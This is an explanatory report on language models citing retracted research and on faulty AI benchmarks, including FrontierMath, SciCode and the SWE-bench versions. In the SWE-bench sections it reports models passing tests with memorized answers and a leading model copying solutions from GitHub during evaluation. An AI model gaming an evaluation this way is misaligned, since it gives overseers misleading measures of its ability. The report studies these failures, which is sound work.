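*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed articles. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or other known concerns. The model rated each article's quality 30 times on a scale from 1 to 4. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles averaged between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading").

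This is only indirect evidence about what the model had learned, because the researchers hadn't asked it about retractions. They had also accidentally submitted two articles with the retraction notice in place of the abstract. Their average scores were 1.01 and 1.13, so the model did give articles lower scores when the input included the notice.

The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of its answers were at least partly positive, and it called the claim false in only 1%. Some retracted claims may be true, and the researchers didn't test claims from sound articles for comparison, so this share is hard to interpret. But the model also endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah. The only fossil of this species was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.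 The model was more careful about several Covid-19 claims.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access whether 161 articles had been retracted. All the articles had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%. The articles' retractions were among the most publicized, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary ones.

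All three models correctly labeled the same 14 articles as retracted. Chance agreement would have produced fewer than one, so they had retained some information about retractions from training. But the detailed reasons they gave for retractions were usually wrong. When they denied a retraction, they often explained that the title and abstract showed no sign of it, as if they had only searched the text in the prompt.

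Thelwall also tested 34,070 sound articles and got 55 false alarms. That is about 0.1% of the usable answers, although nearly half of the answers were missing or in the wrong format. Even a low rate matters because retractions are rare. Suppose journals have retracted 20 of 10,000 papers. A model that recognizes 16% of the retracted papers would correctly flag about 3. With a false-alarm rate of 0.11%, it would also flag 11 sound papers, so nearly four out of five of its warnings would be wrong.

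These models also could not make up for missing notices by assessing the research themselves. When Thelwall asked whether the articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma answered yes for almost all of them.

Chatbots can also wrongly flag unretracted papers far more often. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 works by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers but only about 4.5% of the other authors' work, which suggests they judged papers partly by author.

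### Whether web search fixes the problem

A tool that searches the web can find a notice published after its model's training ended. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how much search helps with facts that have recently changed, such as who runs a company. The old answers are outdated rather than withdrawn, but the model still has to replace what it learned with newer information. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, got 23% of open questions right without search. With search, about 94% of the answers it gave were right.

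In more than half of its searches, Luna read only the snippets on the results page. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after a successor had taken over. In a test that gave seven model setups identical search results, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. A retraction is probably easy to miss in the same way, since a snippet may show the paper's finding without the retraction notice.

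A model can still endorse an outdated claim when it has the right page. Gemma endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the right page itself, but none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Qwen3-8b, a smaller model, endorsed 8 of 49 even with the page in the prompt. In some failed cases, measurements inside Qwen3-8b showed the new answer ahead at first, before the old one overtook it in the final layers.

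Tests with retracted papers give less encouraging results, but most are from 2025. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test of four research tools on questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit referred to 5 of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without a warning about the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in a repeat test two months later it cited only 5.

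Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't get all five right for any paper.

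The standard was strict enough that an answer calling a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. In the topic overviews alone, ChatGPT 5 included a retracted paper without warning in 3 of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8. A chatbot may also fail to cite a retracted paper for reasons unrelated to caution. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots to identify 93 retracted stem cell studies from their conclusions. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it made up references in 82 of its answers. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about 60% of them.

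In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, compared how AI research tools handle a famous retracted paper and an obscure one. Ai2 ScholarQA mentioned the famous paper's retraction but missed the obscure one's, perhaps because it relied on what other papers had written about them. Undermind caught only the obscure paper's retraction, because its record of that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title and its record of the famous one didn't. OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research tools, which search the general web, caught both.

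Other tools had the right status in their search results but left it out of their written answers. Tay also uploaded a copy of a retracted paper with "RETRACTED" stamped across every page, and several tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini, summarized it without a warning. Tay tested only two papers, but the examples show that a correct label in a database doesn't guarantee a warning to the reader.

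The problem persisted as of October 2026. For *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper that its journal had retracted in 2017 and didn't mention the retraction. It also recommended a paper on the immune system as the "one authoritative citation", although its journal had retracted it in 2024 for falsified data. Two examples can't show how often ChatGPT recommends retracted papers.

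Search helps but doesn't reliably fix the problem. The most promising approach is for the tool, rather than the language model, to check every retrieved paper against a retraction list and add any warning automatically. This check still can't catch a false document that nobody has retracted. *DRNoise*, a 2026 test of AI agents that write research reports, found that a single plausible false document could lead them to a wrong conclusion, even on tasks they had previously solved.

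These errors could spread further when AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and judge the results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) recommends testing whether such systems notice retractions and requiring disclosure of their training data. Chauhan also estimates that a three-stage system could amplify the bias in published research by a factor of 2.18. The figure is the product of three assumed multipliers (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), so it illustrates how small biases might compound but doesn't measure any real system.

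### Removing bad data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is a group of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, ideally without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed much of it for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly what to remove.

Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied a harder case, in which developers discover that some of their data is wrong but can identify only part of it. The share they can identify is

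γ = identified bad examples / all bad examples.

If a corpus has 1,000 bad examples and the developer finds 300 (γ = 0.3), retraining without those 300 leaves the other 700 in place, and the new model can learn the same errors from them. For privacy requests, researchers judge faster methods by comparing them with retraining without the deleted data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains that retraining can't be the standard here because the retrained model may still be wrong. Goel and colleagues found that most existing methods, including retraining, work well only when developers have identified most of the bad data.

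Databases list retracted papers, but not the news articles, reviews and later papers that repeat a retracted finding. A developer who found every retracted paper could therefore still have identified only a small share (γ) of the affected data. Goel and colleagues studied incorrect or manipulated data in general, and their results don't show how well unlearning would work on a finding that many documents describe in different words.

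Unlearning may also be the wrong goal. If a model forgot Wakefield's vaccine paper, it couldn't warn a parent who asked about it. Removing the wrong version of a law also doesn't teach a model the right one. Gracia recommends giving each document a field that points to its correction or retraction, so that developers can remove, replace or label the text. The larger models used such labels well when they appeared in a prompt, but Gracia didn't test whether labels in training data would have the same effect.

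## How much AI scores change when a faulty benchmark is repaired

Researchers can measure how far off a faulty benchmark's scores were by grading the same models on the original and repaired versions. This is the closest AI equivalent of recalculating a meta-analysis without its retracted trials. In the published cases, the typical change ranges from about 4 percentage points to more than 50. The models' ranking often changes much less, with some clear exceptions.

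### A formula for a faulty test

A faulty task can reject right answers, as pylint-4551 did, or accept wrong ones. Suppose a share *d* of a test's tasks fails every answer, a share *g* passes every answer, and the rest work properly. A model that can truly solve a share *a* of the tasks will then get

score = (1 − d − g) × a + g.

If d and g are both 10%, a model with a true ability of 50% scores 0.8 × 50% + 10% = 50%. The score is right even though a fifth of the tasks are broken, because the two errors cancel. They cancel only at a true ability of 50%, so on the same test a model with a true ability of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true ability of 20% scores 26%.

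If d is 30% and g is zero, nothing cancels. The 90% model scores 63%, and even a perfect model can't score above 70%.

The formula also explains why rankings tend to stay the same after a repair. If one model is truly 10 points better than another, it scores 7 points higher on this last test, so it still ranks above the other. The order changes only if the faults affect some models more than others, or if the gap is so small that chance can reverse it.

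### FrontierMath's error rate

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed it with funding from OpenAI. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%.

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Version 2, released on June 12, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

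One model, GPT-5.4 Pro, has scores on both the original and repaired versions of FrontierMath. The older scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the newer ones come from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter of benchmark results. Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest problems.

| Part of the test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Formula's prediction for version 1 |
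|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | About 50% | 82% | 47% |
| Tier 4 | 38% | 59% | 36% |

The predictions use the version 2 score as the model's true ability, assume that right answers were marked wrong on every problem later corrected or removed (43% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4), and set g to zero. They come within about 3 points of the real scores, which suggests that most of the errors caused right answers to be marked wrong. This is only a rough check, because Tier 4 has fewer than 50 private problems and the same model can score differently on two runs.

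*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a Backlist digest of posts about AI, reports that all scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

### A conclusion that depended on the error rate

Eight months before the repair, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) had used a much lower error rate to estimate what AI could and couldn't do. The essay counted a problem as within reach if any model had solved it on any run, which was true of 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%.

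Epoch ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times to estimate how many more the models might solve with further attempts. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points to the share solved at least once, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. The essay's guess, based on this and similar data for another model, was that all the models together would level off below 70%. It then allowed 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the models probably couldn't solve the remaining 20%.

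The audit later found errors in about 43% of the problems in these tiers. Repeating the subtraction with that figure gives

100% − 70% − 43% = −13%.

A negative share is impossible, so the 70% must have included some faulty problems or been too high. Either way, the estimate that 20% of the problems were beyond the models is no longer supported. The audit left 57% of the problems in these tiers unchanged, and models had already solved the same share. The two groups may not contain the same problems, but models may have been close to solving all the sound ones.

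Epoch had also run GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, without a single success. If a problem's answer key is wrong, even a correct answer is marked as a failure, so these results don't necessarily confirm, as they seemed to, that more attempts wouldn't help.

The essay openly relied on guesswork, and 10% was higher than any estimate Epoch had at the time. Its title may still be right, because no model can be expected to match an incorrect answer key. But readers would have taken the title as a claim about the models, when much of the shortfall came from the test.

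### Repairs that left the ranking mostly intact

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on computer tasks that they carry out by typing commands. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, although people and AI tools had reviewed the tasks before release. In one task, agents were asked to speed up a database query. The tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't mention this. Twelve tasks developed faults after release because software packages or websites they relied on had changed.

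The researchers repaired the tasks and re-scored 19 agents on the new version, 2.1. Their summary gives an increase in accuracy of over 10 points, but this describes the largest changes, which reached 12 points. The line they fitted to the results is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

so an agent that used to score 60% would typically score about 64.5%. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks, and some repairs took away passes that agents hadn't earned.

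No agent moved more than three places. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 2,500 expert-level questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. It confirmed 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. It reports that the corrections raised scores by 7 to 10 points on average. The seven models in its main table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points and kept the same order, except that two models that had tied no longer did.

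The models' ranking changed more on the questions whose wording or answers had changed. On those questions alone, models gained 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The overall ranking stayed the same because of scores on the rest of the test.

The new scores may be a little too high. The researchers used AI models to help check the answers, so the corrected key could favor answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. But the Qwen model in the table gained only 8.2 points, so there's no sign that the corrections favored it.

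### Repairs that changed the ranking

SciCode tests how well models write programs for research problems in physics, mathematics and other sciences. Each main problem has several parts, and a model must pass all of them to get credit, so one faulty part is enough to fail a model that did everything right. If a problem has four parts and each independently has a 20% chance of being faulty, the chance that all four are sound is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

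In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 192 defects that could fail a correct solution, in 58 of the 64 problems they could repair. In one case, there were two valid ways to finish a calculation, but the answer key accepted only one and the instructions didn't specify which. After the repairs, scores across twelve models rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on parts of problems, and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems.

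After the repair, Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems, and Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth on parts of problems. The published scores on the parts give a rank correlation of about 0.31 between the original and repaired versions, far below Terminal-Bench's 0.958.

The gaps between the models' original scores probably explain much of this. The top six were within 5 points of one another on the original parts, whereas the seven models on Humanity's Last Exam were spread over 20 points. Most of the SciCode scores also come from a single run, so some of the reshuffling is due to chance. Even so, Kimi K3's lead on the original test was a very weak reason to choose it.

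Even a low error rate can reorder models when they all score close to the maximum. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, are invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last on the original questions to second place after the revision. The corrections came from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025).

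This invented example, with 1,000 questions of which 50 have a wrong answer key, shows how such a reversal can happen:

| Model | Right on 950 sound questions | Matches the key on 50 faulty ones | Original score | Score without faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 940 | 0 | 94.0% | 98.9% |
| B | 920 | 30 | 95.0% | 96.8% |

Model A is better at mathematics but scores lower than Model B because it never gives the wrong answers that the key marks as correct. Model B might give those answers because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, or because the key was in its training data.

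Truong and colleagues look for faulty questions by comparing how models do on each question with their overall scores. Models with high overall scores should do better on a sound question than models with low ones. If they do worse, an expert checks the question. Up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be faulty. The method assumes that a test measures a single ability, so it can also flag a good question that needs a different skill.

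Truong and colleagues studied nine benchmarks, but Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article from their own university, says they examined thousands and found that as many as one in twenty are invalid. The one-in-twenty figure refers to questions in one of the nine benchmarks.

### A fault that made agents look better

Most of these repairs raised scores because the faulty tasks mainly rejected right answers. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault in τ-bench that inflated scores instead. τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customers' requests, partly by checking whether it made the right changes to a shop's database.

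The scoring program resets the database and carries out the correct solution to determine what the database should look like, then leaves it in that state. This is harmless when the benchmark's own software runs the test, because that software has already recorded what the agent did. But Chen's software scored each run again after the run had ended, when the database already contained the correct solution, so an agent that had only said goodbye could pass.

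Chen had saved every action the agents took in 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed them on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Because of the fault, 1,244 of the 1,491 runs that should have failed had been marked as passes. The correction didn't turn any failures into passes.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 |
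| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third after the benchmark was repaired. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was well within the margin of error, so the old scores weren't enough to determine which agent was best. The corrected scores aren't enough either, because the two leading Qwen agents are only 1.2 points apart, but they do show that both are better than the DeepSeek agent.

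The drops differ partly because the fault can hide more failures for an agent that fails more often. Even the corrected scores could be slightly too high, because the scoring program also checks that the agent's reply contains certain text, and it can accept a wrong number that contains the right one.

The 29-point overstatement came from the way Chen's software used τ-bench. The same error would affect other people's scores only if they scored runs in the same way.

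### Thresholds and progress

A buyer who wants the best model can often rely on the ranking from a faulty test, as long as the leader is well ahead. A rule that depends on a fixed score is much more vulnerable to the test's faults. For example, if a company required a success rate of at least 90% before letting an agent handle customers' orders, three of the four agents would qualify on Chen's original scores, but none would on the corrected scores.

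A faulty benchmark can also keep a model's score below a threshold for dangerous capabilities. FrontierMath isn't a safety test, but suppose a developer had to add safeguards once a model solved 60% of a test like it. GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on version 1 and 82% on version 2, so only the version 2 score would have triggered the rule.

The developer could try to correct for the faults by rearranging the formula:

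true ability = (score − g) / (1 − d − g).

This works only if the developer knows the error rates. If g is zero and d is 7%, Epoch's original estimate, a score of 50% implies a true ability of 54%, which is still below the threshold. If d is 43%, the same score implies 88%. Using the original estimate, the developer would have made a small correction and reached the wrong decision with more confidence.

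A threshold score also depends on how the developer runs the test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with another set of tools, Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues gave the agents up to 32 times as long. With Terminus-2, the model could do most of the same tasks but worked more slowly and ran out of time, so a safety test with a strict time limit could underestimate what a model can do.

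Errors in the answer key are a particular problem when a rule requires near-perfect reliability. If people know that about 5% of a test is faulty, they may treat a score of 95% as perfect and blame the key for the remaining mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from 15 benchmarks to remove these errors and found that leading models still failed on simple tasks, including elementary math problems.

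Faulty tests also distort measurements of progress. If d is 43% and g is zero, a true improvement from 50% to 90% appears as a rise from about 29% to 51%. As models approach the highest score that the faulty tasks allow, progress can seem to stop. On a public SciCode leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol tied its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 56%. On the repaired parts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.3%, compared with 95.1% for GPT-5.5.

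A chart that joins scores from the old and repaired versions of a test can make the repair look like progress in AI. GPT-5.4 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, for example, rose by about 32 points between the old version and version 2. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that version 2 "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities", which can be true of newer models compared with older ones on the same version.

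FrontierMath scores were already hard to compare before the repair. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch made the limit on how much text a model could process ten times larger in November 2025 and reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Two months later, it fixed two Tier 4 problems, each worth about 2 percentage points because the tier had only 48 private problems. OpenAI's early scores for its o3 model may also have come from a different set of 180 problems, while Epoch's came from 290.

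### Scores without a version

These comparisons are possible only if people know which version produced each score. LLM Reference, a website that compares models, appears to mix the two versions of FrontierMath in one Tier 4 ranking. It ranks GPT-5.5 Pro 11th, with a score of 39.6% from April 2026, before version 2 existed, alongside models with version 2 scores. By that ranking, GPT-5.5 Pro would be far behind the older GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 59% on version 2.

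The problem is worse when many people publish their own repairs. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A Lean benchmark consists of problems translated into this language for a model to prove. The computer can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the translation matches the original problem.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five of these benchmarks. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, many of them about the same problems in different versions, and proved that 398 were real faults. Some translations were false statements that no model could prove. The researchers corrected 20 faulty problems that neither of two models had solved. One model then solved three of them and the other solved two.

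Other translations made the problem too easy by leaving out part of it. Success rates fell when the researchers tested models on a corrected version of one benchmark, ProofNet. Both kinds of fault can occur in the same benchmark and partly cancel, as in the formula, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence that the individual problems are sound.

One of the five benchmarks, miniF2F, has at least five widely used versions, with different corrections and sometimes different sets of problems. The checks proved 13 faults in one early version and none in two others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that papers often don't specify which version they used, so readers can't tell whether one paper's higher score came from an easier version.

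## The SWE-bench tests and what users did after OpenAI withdrew its support

SWE-bench has had several versions since 2023, and OpenAI withdrew its support from two of them within five months. Both withdrawals have exact dates and published reasons, so it is possible to check what developers, ranking sites and researchers did afterwards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Researchers release SWE-bench, built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects |
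| August 13, 2024 | OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators release Verified, a screened set of 500 tasks |
| February 23, 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has stopped reporting Verified scores and recommends Pro |
| July 8, 2026 | OpenAI retracts the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken |
| October 2026 | Scale AI and Reflection AI, another AI company, release Pro V2, with 642 tasks |

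OpenAI created Verified to fix problems in the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people checking each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks screened. The best score for GPT-4o, then a leading model, rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on Verified. Verified had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so some of the gain probably came from removing tasks that no model could fairly pass.

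In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the test.

### Unfair tests and remembered answers

OpenAI found two faults in Verified. Some tests rejected correct code, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, shows the first fault. The model has to fix a function that misses one solution to an equation. The original fix addressed three separate issues and came with tests for all of them, but the task describes only one. A model that fixes only that issue therefore fails.

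A task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, shows contamination. The hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions don't explicitly request. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning versions of Django. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes. Contamination makes an unfair test like this much easier, because the model remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

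OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because the post doesn't give the number of tasks each model had memorized.

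Contamination was no surprise. OpenAI had warned when it released Verified that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

According to its *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, Scale AI took Pro's public tasks from projects with strict sharing licenses to reduce the risk of contamination. In February, OpenAI checked Pro for contamination and found less than in Verified. OpenAI's post doesn't mention checking Pro for unfair tests, so OpenAI seems to have recommended Pro as a replacement after examining it for only one of the two faults.

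### What 59.4% and 30% refer to

OpenAI reported faults in 59.4% of the Verified tasks it audited. It's easy to misread this as the share of the whole test. OpenAI audited only 138 tasks, which it chose because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. The share of all tasks known to be faulty is

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 tasks, and 82 / 500 ≈ 16%.

Models fail unfair tasks more often than fair ones, so unfair tasks are overrepresented in a sample of failures. For 59.4% of the whole test to be faulty, 215 of the other 362 tasks, which o3 had solved consistently, would also have to be faulty. The true share is probably somewhat above 16%, because this audit did not cover those 362 tasks, which would include most of the tests that accept incomplete work.

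The estimate for Pro, about 30%, has a different basis and lies between the results of two reviews. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI had two groups examine those. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the whole test), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

As a share of all tasks, the known fault rate was about 16% for Verified and 30% for Pro. The 59.4% figure for Verified is not a share of all tasks, so comparing it with Pro's 30% makes Pro look sounder than it was. Some of the difference between 16% and 30% may come from how the audits chose tasks, but these figures don't show that Pro had fewer unfair or broken tasks.

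Press reports varied in how closely they followed the July announcement. The Decoder included the 30% figure in its headline. The Stack called Scale's tests "broken" in its headline without giving a number. It also reported that OpenAI wanted developers to "ditch" Pro, which is stronger than OpenAI's advice to examine the results carefully.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total. That figure doesn't measure how many tasks gave wrong results. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the grader from running irrelevant tests. Another 15 had changes to the instructions that fixed no defect.

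### Scores that should have been impossible

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on Verified in July 2026, according to DataNorth's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic*. It therefore failed 20 of the 500 tasks and passed at least 62 of the 82 faulty ones. If all 82 had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 84%.

Claude Opus 5 may have remembered the answers, or it may have guessed what the hidden tests required. For example, a good programmer might choose the function name `get_annotation` without being told. OpenAI could also have been too harsh in calling some tasks nearly impossible. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but if a model passes at least 62 tasks with unfair tests, its training data probably helped.

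The same problem arises with SWE-bench Pro. If the tests for 30% of the tasks had rejected every answer, the maximum score would have been 70%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work, and some models copied the answers. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 would have added about 16 percentage points to its score.

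The repairs also removed many of the unfair failures. One Pro task involves listing the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to report "Sample.app". No setup the researchers tried passed this task before they added the missing rule to the instructions, and all five they tested afterwards did. For each revised instruction, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text, and the researchers kept the revision only if that solution passed.

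Pro V2's software blocks models from looking up solutions during the test, but it doesn't prevent them from using memorized ones. The solutions were public before developers trained the models.

### What developers reported afterwards

Six days after OpenAI's February recommendation, Cognition, which makes coding agents, published *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, in which Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had chosen Pro "following OpenAI's recommendation". This is unusually direct evidence that a company relied on the recommendation. OpenAI also used Pro for its own GPT-5.4 and reported a score of 57.7%, according to figures that CAIS collected.

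The evidence that anyone stopped using a test because of a withdrawal is much weaker. The table covers five model announcements, using the developers' pages where possible and press coverage otherwise. The scores for Claude Fable 5 come from DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Pro score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the software developer Simon Willison, and the Pro score for Claude Opus 5 comes from gmagazine, a small website. The source for GPT-6 Astra is The Next Web (2026). A dash means the source gives no score.

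| Model | Announced in 2026 | Verified | Pro | Mention of the faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.6 preview | March 1 | — | Reported | Calls Pro "less contaminated" than earlier tests |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 95.0% | 80.3% | None beside the scores in DataNorth's report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | — | 64.6% | In a separate OpenAI post the day before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 96.0% | 79.2% | None in Anthropic's launch article |
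| GPT-6 Astra | September | — | — | No score to qualify |

SWE-bench Verified scores for new models were still appearing four and five months after OpenAI withdrew its support. The most surprising score is GPT-5.6 Sol's on SWE-bench Pro. Willison describes it as self-reported, so OpenAI seems to have published it one day after retracting its advice to use that test. The wording of the retraction allowed this.

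People can keep using a score to describe a model after its developer stops promoting it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* doesn't mention either test in its text and emphasizes newer ones, such as Frontier-Bench and CursorBench. But DataNorth included the 96.0% on Verified in a one-sentence summary of the model, along with its release date and price.

Pro V2 came out after the five announcements, so none of them could have included it. Dan and colleagues tested 11 systems on it, and Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the tasks. Leading developers have little reason to report a test on which they all score close to 100%, even if its tasks are now sound. The researchers therefore suggest other uses for it, such as comparing cheaper models. They also provide a harder set of 51 tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

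A competing repair, called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, corrects 102 tasks. A buyer who sees scores labeled "SWE-bench Verified" and "SWE-Bench Pro Verified" could easily assume they come from the same test.

Organizations that track AI models responded more clearly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed" at the top. Further down, it still gives Epoch's older estimate that 5–10% of the tasks have errors, below the 16% that OpenAI's audit found. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that the firm removed its set of hard Pro tasks in June 2026, before OpenAI's retraction.

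### OpenAI's timing

Willison suggested a self-interested reason for OpenAI's retraction. OpenAI published its criticism of SWE-bench Pro the day before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% on the test, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

OpenAI's models had scored unusually low on Pro for some time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex software with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on the Pro part of Artificial Analysis's index and between 64 and 84 on the other parts. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, another test, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which moved it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

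Those numbers also support a more charitable reading, since a test that disagrees so sharply with others may be flawed. Others had already found serious problems with Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May that Pro's files contained each project's full history, including the correct solution, and that Claude models had been reading it. That finding came from Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE and so had a reason to criticize Pro. But Dan and colleagues cite a user's 2025 report of the same leak, made before OpenAI recommended the test.

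The strongest evidence for OpenAI's criticism is that Scale AI helped repair or discard 480 SWE-bench Pro tasks, even though it had reason to defend the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still trailed Claude Opus 5 after the repairs, failing 29 tasks on Pro V2 while Opus 5 failed four. The gap between them shrank from about 15 percentage points to 4, mostly because both models were close to the maximum score.

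The launch may well explain why OpenAI published the audit on July 8 rather than a month later, but the timing is no reason to doubt the results, which other people could check and largely did. Readers who dismissed the retraction as marketing would have kept trusting a faulty test.

### Safety decisions that used the scores

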